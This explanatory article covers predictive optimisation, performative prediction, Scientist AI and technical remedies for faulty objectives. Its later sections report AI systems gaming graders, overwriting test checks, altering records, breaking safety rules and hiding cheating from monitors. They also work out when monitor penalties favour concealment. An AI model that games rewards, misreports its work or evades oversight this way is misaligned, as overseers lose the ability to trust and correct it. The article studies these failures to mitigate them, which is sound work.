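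Errors can fall unequally across groups even when a model is well calibrated. Suppose a model gives everyone a risk of either 60% or 20%, both figures are right on average in each group, and a court detains everyone at 60%. In one group of 1,000 people, 500 get the higher score. The court then detains 200 of the 600 people who would not have reoffended, or 33%. In another group of 1,000, only 200 get the higher score, and the court detains 80 of the 720 who would not have reoffended, or 11%. The gap arises because 40% of the first group reoffend and only 28% of the second. The model cannot close it while using just these two scores and keeping both right on average in each group. Giving everyone their group's average risk would close the gap, since nobody would reach 60%, but the scores would no longer distinguish between individuals in the same group.

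Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight in detail. They found concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in all eight. They chose these eight because they were widely used and had serious consequences, and they drew the flaws from past controversies. The result is good evidence that the flaws are common in important systems, but it does not show how often those systems make worse decisions than the alternative would.

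Researchers also disagree about how often a decision-maker needs only a forecast. Kleinberg and colleagues contrast deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast of rain, with deciding whether to hold a rain dance, which requires knowing whether the dance causes rain. They believe that many policy problems resemble the umbrella decision. Wang and colleagues report that they found no real case in which a decision-maker could choose the best response without knowing its effects. For example, knowing who will probably miss a court date does not settle whether to detain them or try to help them attend.

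### Predicting cost instead of need

ImpactPro, a product of the US company Optum, helps decide which patients enter a programme for people at high medical risk. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest need for care. As Wang and colleagues recount, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that the model instead predicted healthcare costs, which are a poor proxy for need when some people have less access to care. Obermeyer's team found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs.

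For example, two patients might have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One sees several specialists and will cost $12,000 next year. The other lives far from a clinic, often goes without treatment and will cost $5,000. If the programme admits everyone with a forecast above $10,000, it will admit the first patient and reject the second even if its cost forecasts are perfect.

This system's target measured the wrong concept, an error that Pan and colleagues call ontological misspecification. The problem arose without anyone gaming the system or the system searching for a loophole. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal it, and a more accurate model of costs would reproduce the gap in spending more faithfully. The hospital would have to choose a different target, such as the number of chronic conditions that get worse within a year, which requires somebody to decide what "need"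 means.

### Would people decide any better?

Defenders of prediction can reply that human decisions share most of these flaws. Judges also rely on past arrests, make different errors for different groups and cannot foresee a spur-of-the-moment crime. Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They describe human judgement as noisy, costly and biased, and call it arbitrary because a judge need not even state a goal. They also cite criticisms that bureaucratic rules often have vague aims and crude categories, and that officials rarely test them.

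A predictive model may be no better than the people it replaces. In a study that Wang and colleagues cite, COMPAS predicted reoffending no more accurately than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A simple model with two inputs did almost as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. Well-designed formulas that a person can calculate by hand are as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. An agency that distrusts human judgement could therefore publish a short formula that a defendant's lawyer can check, and lose little or no accuracy.

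The comparison with people weakens the claim that predictive optimisation is illegitimate by default, because the same standard would rule out many human decisions. The case for making developers supply the evidence still stands, because they advertise the gains in accuracy and fairness and usually hold the data that would confirm or refute those claims. The researchers' summary, *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, offers 27 questions that campaigners can put to a developer or developers can use themselves.

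Scale also matters, because when many offices use the same model, a person it wrongly turns down gets the same answer at all of them. Human officials make different mistakes, so a person turned down by one may succeed with another.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

*Performativity* is the power of a prediction to change the outcome it predicts. A lender's forecast can do this, because borrowers with worse forecasts pay higher interest, which makes their loans harder to repay. Suppose the actual default rate in a group of similar borrowers is

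default rate = 10% + ½ × forecast

If the lender forecasts 20%, the default rate is 10% + 10%, or 20%, and the forecast is exactly right. A lower forecast would be wrong, but fewer people would default. The last column gives the expected Brier score, the squared-error measure described earlier, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Actual default rate | Defaults per 1,000 borrowers | Expected Brier score |
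|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 100 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 15% | 150 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 20% | 200 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 25% | 250 | 0.19 |

A lender that starts with a forecast of 10% will observe 15% defaults and raise its forecast to 15%. It will then observe 17.5%, then 18.75%, and so on towards 20%. Its error halves each time, so the model seems to be improving while defaults rise from 150 to nearly 200.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave names to the two kinds of solution in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Write L(f, g) for the expected error of forecast f when borrowers are responding to forecast g. A forecast s is *performatively stable* if

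L(s, s) ≤ L(f, s) for every f

This means that no other forecast would fit the outcomes that s produces any better, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A forecast o is *performatively optimal* if

L(o, o) ≤ L(f, f) for every f

The optimal forecast, o, has the smallest error after accounting for each forecast's effect on the outcome. In the example, the stable forecast is 20% and the optimal one is 0%. The 0% forecast is ten points too low, but it has the better Brier score because it makes defaults rarer, and rare events are easier to predict.

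"Optimal" here refers only to prediction error. In this case the forecast with the smallest error also leads to the fewest defaults, but that isn't always true. If the default rate were 10% plus nine-tenths of the forecast, a forecast of 100% would make every borrower default and earn a perfect Brier score of 0. A forecast of 0% would keep defaults at 10% but earn a worse score of 0.10. Selecting a system for its accuracy after release would therefore favour the forecast that causes the most defaults.

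The lender can't announce a 0% default rate either, because an interest rate based on no defaults would not cover the losses when 10% of borrowers default. Someone has to decide how to weigh the lender's losses against the borrowers', and that decision can't be derived from the forecast.

### Unemployed workers and patients with asthma

*Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) examines two cases in which acting on accurate forecasts can do harm. In one, employment offices predict who will stay unemployed for a long time. Some policymakers want to withhold the best training from the workers at highest risk because they think it would be wasted on them. In Swiss data, high-risk workers had been less likely to get the most effective training, although they stood to gain the most from it. Withholding it would help keep them unemployed, which would make the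 forecast appear correct.

In the other case, a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. If doctors sent these patients home because of their low risk scores, more of them would die. That mistake would show up in the records, but a self-fulfilling forecast would look accurate because the predicted outcome happens.

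Making the forecast accurate after release does not solve the problem. Suppose doctors treat asthma patients according to their predicted risk of death. A very low score would prove wrong because patients would get little treatment and many would die. A very high score would also prove wrong, because patients would get intensive treatment and few would die. A moderate score might prove accurate, because it would lead to moderate care and a moderate number of deaths, but patients would do worse than under the intensive care they used to get.

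Modellers could instead choose whichever forecast leads to the best result. Zezulka and Genin object that this turns a forecast into a way of managing the people who read it. In their hypothetical example, modellers lower the risk scores of unemployed women in Graz because caseworkers there reserve training for people at moderate risk. The caseworkers eventually notice and start reserving training for people with low scores, who are more often men.

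They recommend forecasting what would happen under each available choice. An employment office would see a worker's chance of finding a job with training and without it, and the lender would see a default rate for each interest rate. People who disagree about who deserves help could all use these figures. But each worker either gets the training or doesn't, so one of the two forecasts can never be checked directly. The same lack of a comparison makes optimising systems hard to evaluate.

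### Tool AI, oracle AI and Scientist AI

Some researchers hope to make very capable AI safe by building it as a predictor without goals. This resembles two earlier ideas. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for *tool AI*, which would suggest options and leave the decision to the user, as Google Maps does with routes. That same year, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed *oracle AI*, which would only answer questions.

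Calling a system a "tool" or an "oracle" does not guarantee that it only predicts. A route planner is a tool with little autonomy, but it optimises because it searches for the fastest route. An oracle, which answers questions, could be an agent that picks its answers for their effects on the reader.

The most developed current proposal is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to general-purpose agents. Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build it. In its research overview, LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act, and says it aims to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

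Current training methods may give models unintended goals in two ways. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate people, possibly including their drive to preserve themselves. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers for their effects, such as a user's approval. A capable system would do better at almost any goal if it stayed switched on and gained resources, so it could come to pursue these things without anyone having asked. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor designed to remove both sources of unintended goals.

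To avoid imitation, the system would train on data that labels "someone claimed X" separately from "X is true". Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements would count as facts. The Predictor, the central part of the system, would estimate how likely a claim is to be true, given everything in the data.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a bridge is safe. If it is safe, its engineer would say so 90% of the time. If it isn't, she would still call it safe 60% of the time, because her employer wants her to. A model that predicts text should give a 75% chance that she will call it safe. Once she has, the Predictor should put the chance that the bridge is safe at 0.45 / 0.75, or 60%. A user who asks about the bridge needs the 60%, and a model trained only on what people write has no separate way to express it.

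### Could a predictor steer the world?

A predictor could become more accurate by making its forecasts come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game.

LawZero addresses this with *consequence-invariant training*, in which nothing may depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data. Developers may not reward it for what happens after it gives an answer, or pick the version that was most accurate in use. This rule would prevent the lender in the extreme example from selecting the model that makes everyone default.

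Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add later observations to the training data and retrain. An ordinary lending model retrained this way would drift towards forecasting 20% defaults, although nobody had rewarded it for influencing borrowers. The Scientist AI design therefore treats each released forecast as an action whose effects the Predictor must also model. The Predictor should be able to estimate that announcing 10% leads to 15% defaults.

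A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, so something still has to determine which forecast to announce. Suppose savers will panic and a bank will probably fail if the Predictor puts the chance of failure at 90%, but they will stay calm if it puts the chance at 5%. Either forecast would be accurate once announced. Under the proposal, separate software chooses between them using explicit criteria that people can audit. This is better than leaving the choice to an opaque model, but those criteria are a stated objective, and people can get them wrong.

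### The 2026 safety result

Even if training never rewards a predictor for influencing the world, it might produce a dangerous one by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of this:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

All possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, before training has favoured any of them. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

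The grouping matters because accurate predictors are also extremely rare among randomly initialised networks, yet training finds them. Rarity is reassuring only if training does not favour dangerous predictors over safe ones that perform equally well. Bengio and colleagues argue that consequence-invariant training does not favour them, so C should be small.

They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. If a harmful plan needed 20 false assurances of safety, and each had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10⁴⁰. But errors may share a cause. A predictor that consistently underestimates one kind of cyberattack could give all 20 false assurances because of a single fault. The proof does not establish how small C and R would be in a real system, so most of the safety case depends on these arguments.

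The network could also run its own search in pursuit of a hidden goal, a risk that Hubinger and colleagues raised. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a search would either appear in the system's written explanations or require a sustained pattern of errors that training penalises. They concede that the network could hold beliefs it cannot put into words. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that the system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* is more sceptical and predicts the same kinds of alignment failure as in agentic AI.

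The result covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, hostile inputs, interactions between several Predictors, or agents built on a Predictor. It also defines danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the training data, so a hazard that the data do not reveal would not count. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

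### Progress towards a working system

The 2026 paper sets out requirements for labelling the training data but no finished method. The design also calls for training the Predictor from scratch instead of adapting a language model, although experiments with adapted models could provide early evidence. Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million to LawZero, and NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

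Meanwhile, Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether ordinary language models already have one property that Scientist AI's training is meant to produce, which is consistency between related probabilities. Suppose a model thinks there is a 70% chance that a news source is careful. It thinks a report is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% likely if not. It should then give the report a probability of

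0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%

A model's answers conflict if it gives a probability of 60% when asked directly but its other answers imply a different figure. Potash put such questions to seven models, each in a separate conversation so that the model could not see its other answers. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came within about two percentage points of consistency on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had substantial inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. These were typically about seven to nine points for probabilities near 50%.

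Longer reasoning did not make the answers more consistent. The inconsistent answers had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those of consistent answers from the same model. An overseer could therefore use inconsistency as a warning sign even when nobody knows the right answer.

The findings are mixed for Scientist AI. Some models give nearly consistent probabilities without special training, which suggests that consistency is achievable. But consistent probabilities do not show that a system has no goals. Claude Opus 5.5 was among the most consistent models and still cheated in some of Gray Swan's test runs.

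### Turning a predictor into an agent

A few lines of code can turn a good predictor into an optimiser. The clinic's managers could use one to forecast how many slots would be filled with 20 bookings, 21 bookings and so on, then have a program choose the number of bookings with the highest forecast. The program would overbook just as the optimiser in the first section did, even if every forecast was accurate, because the managers' faulty objective would now be in the program instead of the model.

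Bengio accepts that this is possible and has made it part of the plan. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he explained that an honest predictor can estimate the probability that an action will achieve a user's goal and a safety goal. Choosing actions by these estimates produces a policy. He wants agents built this way to keep the Predictor's guarantees, but the 2026 proof does not cover such agents.

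Optimisation pressure is the main difficulty. The Predictor could serve as a guardrail that blocks any action whose predicted probability of harm is too high. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000. It will almost certainly stop an agent that proposes a single harmful action, but if the agent tries 10,000 different ones and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. Bengio warns that a clever policy could find the guardrail's errors, much as jailbreaks do. His remedy includes having the Predictor estimate how far to trust each answer, so that the system can reject questions it cannot answer reliably.

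That remedy works only if the Predictor can detect where its own judgements are unreliable. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing the Predictor's judgements with partly independent controls, which would help if the controls and the Predictor fail in different cases.

The guardrail also needs a stated objective. It estimates the chance of outcomes its designers marked as harmful, and somebody sets the level of risk at which it withholds an answer. If the designers list deaths and thefts but leave out loss of privacy, even a perfect predictor will let through an action that exposes everyone's medical records.

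### Competition from agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete systems that only advise, because an agent can act without waiting for a person. It can also become more capable by choosing which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time.

If a system recommends 10,000 actions a day and a person spends one minute approving each, the company needs about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A competitor that lets its agent act without approval saves those wages and responds faster. It may also make more mistakes, but it will have a reason to slow down only if it bears the resulting losses.

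Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, writes that until recently the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that people want agents. Bengio now argues that the design can be used to build agents, need not cost more and might be more capable. Critics reply that leading models are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

A guardrail is less exposed to this competition because a company can add one and keep its agent, although the company would still have to accept some delay and some wrongly blocked actions. The first planned use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail for other companies' models, which makes commercial sense but leaves the optimising system in place.

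### Which risks remain, and who bears them

Restricting a system to prediction removes some risks only under certain conditions, and it passes others to the people who use the forecasts.

| Risk | What happens if the system only predicts | Who has to manage it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming a reward by acting on the world | Largely removed, provided that nobody trains or selects the system for the effects of its answers | The developer |
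| Predicting the wrong thing, such as cost instead of need | Remains | Whoever chooses the target |
| Forecasts that change the outcome | Remains | Whoever decides what to announce and how to respond |
| Rare, very large errors | Remains, but does more harm once someone searches the forecasts for the best action | Whoever runs the search |
| A wrong objective for the decision | Moves out of the system | Whoever sets the threshold or chooses the action |

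Leaving the objective to a person helps if that person has the time, knowledge and authority to disagree with the forecast. A doctor who knows why asthma patients used to survive pneumonia can ignore a low risk score. But people tend to trust algorithmic predictions over human judgement, as Wang and colleagues note, and in many organisations nobody reviews individual cases. Upstart, a US lender, has advertised that software fully automates more than 70% of its loans. The developer of Velogica, which assesses applicants for life insurance, claims that human underwriters handle fewer than 5% of applications. In the automated cases, whoever wrote the rule for turning scores into approvals or refusals made the decision before the applicant applied.

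## Which technical measures limit the harm from a faulty objective?

Any system that chooses actions needs an objective, and people will sometimes write a faulty one. Engineers can limit the harm by limiting how hard the system searches, having it treat the objective as uncertain, improving the measurement, or penalising gaming. Penalties need the most care, because they can teach a system to hide its gaming rather than stop.

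### Optimising less

The simplest way to limit the harm is to stop training early. True quality often rises and then falls as a system optimises a proxy, so engineers can measure quality separately at intervals and keep the best version. In the coding experiment by Beigi and colleagues, engineers would have kept a model that passed 49% of the complete tests instead of the final one, which passed 12%. But this requires a second measure that engineers trust and do not use as a training target.

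Developers of language models also subtract a penalty for straying from a trusted version of the model. Wang and colleagues write the resulting objective as

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward for answer y to task x, π is the new policy, and π_ref is the trusted one. KL is the divergence between the two policies, and β sets the strength of the penalty on it.

Suppose the trusted model uses an exploit in one answer in 1,000, and the exploit earns 5 points more than an honest answer. The best policy under this objective multiplies the odds of using the exploit by e^(5/β):

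| Strength of the penalty (β) | Answers that use the exploit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 12.9% |
| 0.5 | 95.7% |

The right penalty strength, β, depends on the size of the scoring error, which designers rarely know. With β at 2, an exploit that adds 20 points to the score would appear in 95.7% of answers.

### Quantilisers

A *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, chooses at random among high-scoring options instead of always taking the one with the highest score. It starts from a trusted distribution, such as the choices experienced staff make, and ranks those choices by the objective. It then keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random, in proportion to how often the staff would choose it.

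Under the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a quantiliser never picks an option x with a probability above P(x)/q, where P(x) is its probability under the trusted distribution. If H(x) is the harm that x does, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm ≤ Σ (P(x)/q) × H(x) = (expected harm of trusted behaviour) / q

If trusted behaviour has an expected harm of 0.01 and q is 0.1, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 0.1. For example, staff might be equally likely to choose any of 1,000 options, ten of which do one unit of harm each. Even if all ten are among the 100 highest-scoring options, the quantiliser picks a harmful one only 10% of the time, whereas a system that always takes the top option might do so every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to drawing an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

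This caution protects against large errors but reduces the gain when errors are ordinary. When the hospital compared 1,000 scheduling rules, its simulator badly overestimated about ten of them, so picking the top-ranked rule gained nothing on average. Picking at random from the top 100 would gain about 1.1 points, because only about ten of those rules were badly overestimated. If the simulator had made only ordinary errors, picking at random from the top 100 would gain about 1.2 points, while picking the top rule would gain 2.3. Setting q too low removes the protection, since at q = 0.01 the hospital would be choosing among the ten overestimated rules.

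The bound holds only if the trusted behaviour is as safe as assumed. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where such a distribution would come from, and there is no obvious answer for tasks that nobody has done before. The bound also covers only one choice. If a quantiliser makes two choices in a row with q = 0.1, it can make a harmful combination up to 100 times as likely, which raises the limit in the example from 0.01 to 1. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses such agents and leaves open how they could adjust their threshold as they learn.

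*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, argues that limiting optimisation in general would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It also describes a narrower method, which limits how far ahead training optimises. In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If the reward depends on passing those tests, the model can earn it by making the tests easy. Under the narrower method, an overseer scores the quality of the tests, and passing them later does not raise that score. This prevented gaming that takes several steps, but it relies on an overseer who can recognise a good step in advance, and it does not stop single-step exploits.

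### Learning the objective from people

A system can treat a written objective as evidence of what people want instead of simply maximising it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) proposes a method for inferring which goals could have led designers to write that objective for the situations they had in mind. If an action in a new situation would serve some of those goals but work against others, a cautious system avoids it.

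Suppose the clinic's managers chose filled slots as the objective when their software could book only 20, 21 or 22 patients. Let c be the harm of turning one patient away, measured in filled slots. The objective then picks the right number, 22, for any c up to about 1.7. If the software later becomes able to book 30 patients, it can compare what the bookings would be worth under each possibility:

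| Harm of turning a patient away (c) | Value of 22 bookings | Value of 30 bookings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.4 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 18.9 | 13.0 |
| 1.7 | 18.6 | 8.1 |

If the three possibilities are equally likely, 22 bookings are worth 19.0 on average and 30 are worth 13.7. The software would therefore stay at 22, although 30 scores higher on its written objective.

In an *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised in 2016, a person and a system share one goal, but only the person knows what it is. The system can therefore do better by asking questions and accepting correction. Suppose it assigns a plan a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Acting immediately has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Asking a person who always judges correctly has an expected value of 6, because that person blocks the plan if it is harmful.

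The value of asking a person depends on the system's estimate of how often that person is wrong. If the estimate is 30%, asking is worth only 3. At 40%, asking is worth no more than acting immediately. A system that wrongly estimates the error rate at 50% would therefore act without asking, even if the person is always right.

Both methods replace a possibly faulty objective with a possibly faulty model of human behaviour. The same behaviour can fit several combinations of goals and mistakes. A patient who misses appointments may not want treatment, or may want it and be unable to afford the bus. A system that treated every thumbs-up as informed approval would infer that people want flattery. Researchers have also tested these methods mainly in simulations, where the researchers know the true goal.

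*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, the published version of the paper by Skalse and colleagues, suggests using rewards learned from people as an aid to training, not as a specification to optimise. It adds that its strict definition of a safe proxy weakens this conclusion, because a proxy that fails the definition might still be safe if optimisation is limited.

### Using several measures

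Several checks are harder to fool than one if they fail in different cases. If three checks each independently pass 10% of gamed answers, only one gamed answer in 1,000 gets past all three. If all three miss the same 5% of gamed answers, at least 50 in 1,000 get through.

A second check can still miss many problems. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reanalyses 266 published training runs in which coding models earned reward for passing a visible test, with a penalty based on a probe, a detector for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In 119 runs, the probe score was low enough to clear the model. In 75 of those, the pass rate was still more than 10 percentage points higher on the visible test than on the full set of tests.

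A second check, which ran the same probe on the original model as it read each answer, ruled out 52 more runs. Of the 67 that passed both checks, 33 still had a gap of more than 10 points. The checks were far from independent because they used the same probe. All 33 had only a weak penalty for diverging from the original model, which suggests that the two kinds of protection work better together.

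### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues train a system to do well even if the true reward is the worst one that fits the evidence. They assume that the true reward has a known correlation, ρ, with the proxy under a reference policy, such as current practice. The gain in true reward over that policy is then at least

ρg − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²)

In this formula, g is the gain in the proxy, in standard deviations, and χ² measures how differently the new policy behaves from the reference policy. Suppose two policies both raise the proxy by 2 standard deviations and ρ is 0.9. If the first has a χ² of 5, it is guaranteed a true gain of at least 1.4. If the second has a χ² of 40, it could do 0.8 worse than current practice. Training on the proxy alone would favour neither policy, but training on the guaranteed gain favours the first, which is safer.

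In five simulated environments, this method had better worst-case results than an earlier method that optimises one fixed proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy. However, somebody has to estimate ρ without seeing the true reward. The guarantee also does not cover any policy that takes actions the reference policy never takes, so the clinic could not use it to decide whether to try 30 bookings.

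### Repairing the test environment

Engineers can also remove opportunities to game the objective. In Thaman's benchmark, one task required agents to find certain records in a large service log, which took about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 model found the answers in the grader's folder and copied them in two steps. When Thaman removed access to the folder, the same agent completed the task as intended.

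Thaman combined this with other repairs, such as protecting the files used for scoring, checking each step and rejecting badly formatted results. Across 13 models, the rate of gaming fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the scoring files helped most, reducing gaming by 41.5% on its own.

This is strong evidence for a remedy that takes little effort, because the original setup resembled common practice and had no planted weaknesses. The benefit may not last, however. None of the models gamed the tasks less when the tasks were harder, and o3's rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits, and the BenchJack audits described earlier revealed new flaws in benchmarks after a round of repairs. When designers can foresee a conflict between instructions, they can state which one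 takes priority, which requires even less effort, as Ozer and Nti's experiment showed.

### When a penalty favours concealment

A developer can withhold the reward each time a monitor detects a system gaming its objective. Hochberg uses a mathematical model to show when this makes the system hide its gaming. In the model, some tasks are impossible to solve honestly, and the system can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a way that is harder to detect, or report that the task is impossible.

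A solved task earns a reward of 1. Suppose honest work takes 0.2 in effort, cheating takes 0.05 and concealing the cheating takes another 0.05. The monitor catches 80% of open cheating and 20% of concealed cheating. These figures are invented, but the formulas behind the table are Hochberg's.

| Action | No response | Penalty if caught | No reward for any cheating | Penalty, plus 0.8 for honest reports |
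|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Honest work on an impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| Reporting an impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

Without a response from the developer, open cheating earns the highest reward on every task. With the penalty, the agent returns to honest work on solvable tasks, where honest work earns a reward of 0.80 and concealed cheating earns 0.70. On impossible tasks, the agent switches from open to concealed cheating. The monitor then raises fewer alarms, so the penalty seems to have worked.

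Concealment pays better than open cheating whenever

d_O − d_K > c

where d_O and d_K are the chances of detecting open and concealed cheating, and c is the cost of concealment. In the example, 0.6 is far more than 0.05. To make concealed cheating unprofitable on impossible tasks, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of it.

An agent that can't tell which tasks are impossible will also conceal cheating on some solvable ones. With these figures, it does so whenever it thinks a task has more than a one-in-eight chance of being impossible.

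A penalty on top of the lost reward could stop the cheating, but here it would have to be more than 3.5 times the reward, or more than seven times if the monitor also flagged 10% of honest work. If the monitor flagged honest work as often as concealed cheating, no penalty would be large enough. Developers also can't easily set the right penalty, because it depends on how much cheating the monitor misses.

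### What happened when developers used penalties

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) finds that stronger penalties suppressed gaming better. Under light, infrequent penalties, the model learned the exploit anyway, but it did so without first learning to evade the monitor, so the failure was at least visible. The experimenters also strengthened the signal by making the monitor more sensitive, but a more sensitive monitor flags more honest work.

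Hochberg's reanalysis also found that gaps of more than 30 points between the visible test and the full tests became less common as the probe penalty rose, falling from 72% of runs without a penalty to 53%, 34% and then 14%. These gaps measure whether the programs worked, so concealment from the probe can't explain the improvement. Hochberg acknowledges that the conditions for concealment have not been tested in the training of real language models.

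Penalising a model for its written reasoning is riskier. Hochberg cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a reasoning model was penalised whenever a second model detected cheating. After prolonged training, it still cheated but no longer revealed its intent, so anyone relying on what it wrote could have thought it had improved. Early in training, the penalised model was more capable than one trained without the penalty, but Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may need to avoid strong pressure on a model's reasoning and accept the loss in performance.

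By Hochberg's account, a model gives up almost nothing by concealment in such cases, because it only has to leave something unwritten. Hochberg also reports that OpenAI leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample, because penalties could teach models to conceal their cheating. This keeps the monitors more trustworthy, but the flagged behaviour is still rewarded, so the developer needs another way to stop it.

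### Incentives to break safety rules

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that earn rewards for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Suppose an agent completes 40% of its missions if it obeys the rule and 90% if it breaks it, earns 10 points for each completed mission, and loses 20 for each detected violation. It averages 4 points per mission by obeying the rule and 9 − 20d by breaking it, where d is the chance of detection, so breaking the rule earns more whenever d is below 25%.

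If the monitor catches 40% of violations at first, obeying earns the agent more reward. If further training makes the agent better at evasion and detection falls to 10%, a violation is worth 7 points, so the training has made the system less safe. Baum argues that such rewards encourage agents to treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what people want.

They can also favour motivated reasoning, even if nobody scores the reasoning, because arguments for breaking a rule lead to more reward when the violation is rewarded. The agents that Ozer and Nti tested wrote such reasoning. Some called the faulty tests "the source of truth" or treated the ban on editing them as a rule for "the normal case". Baum adds that training a model to respect safety rules may not be enough if the model can tell safety training from ordinary tasks and learns to obey the rules only during safety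 training.

This analysis describes what the rewards favour, which training may not always produce. Bengio defends the approach in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, arguing that trained agents search, approximately, for actions that achieve their goals, and that larger models trained for longer search better. OpenAI reports that several frontier models reasoned explicitly during training about what their grader would reward. However, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate a study in which reinforcement learning made a model more inclined to satisfy its grader, and did not find the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

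Economists have studied the same problem in law enforcement, where a large enough fine can make up for rare inspections. Suppose an agent gains 1 point from a violation, the developer audits 1% of tasks, and the evidence survives concealment 80% of the time. A penalty of more than 125 points would deter the agent. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows that a large penalty can make up for rare audits only if evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent cannot find out beforehand which tasks the developer will audit. An agent that could easily find out would break the rules on the other 99%. Stronger audits can also lead the remaining violators to hide their actions better, so the share who are caught may fall.

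Gans and Holden apply this to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The evidence of the main violation survived the agents' observed attempts to alter records. But the agents expected to lose at most the credit for the task, so on a task they could not solve honestly, an unauthorised attempt would leave them no worse off than stopping. Hochberg notes that no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

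### Removing the reward for gaming

The table above shows why removing the reward works better than a penalty. If a developer repairs the faulty test so that only real solutions earn reward, cheating has a negative net return whether or not a monitor notices it, and concealment lowers that return further. With a penalty alone, cheating that the monitor misses still earns the reward.

Screening flagged answers out of the training data also depends on how many bad answers the monitor catches. *Steering RL Training* compares this method with a penalty. In its test environment, a small Qwen model learned to overwrite the function that checked its programs and did so 79% of the time. If a monitor caught only some of those answers, the model would still learn from the rest.

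Developers can repair only the flaws they find, and they tend to find them through monitoring, so the exploits that are hardest to detect may remain. A repair also does not remove what the model has already learned. When Beigi and colleagues took a model that had learned to exploit flawed tests and switched it to complete ones, it largely stopped. When the flawed tests returned, it resumed exploiting them much faster than it had first learned to.

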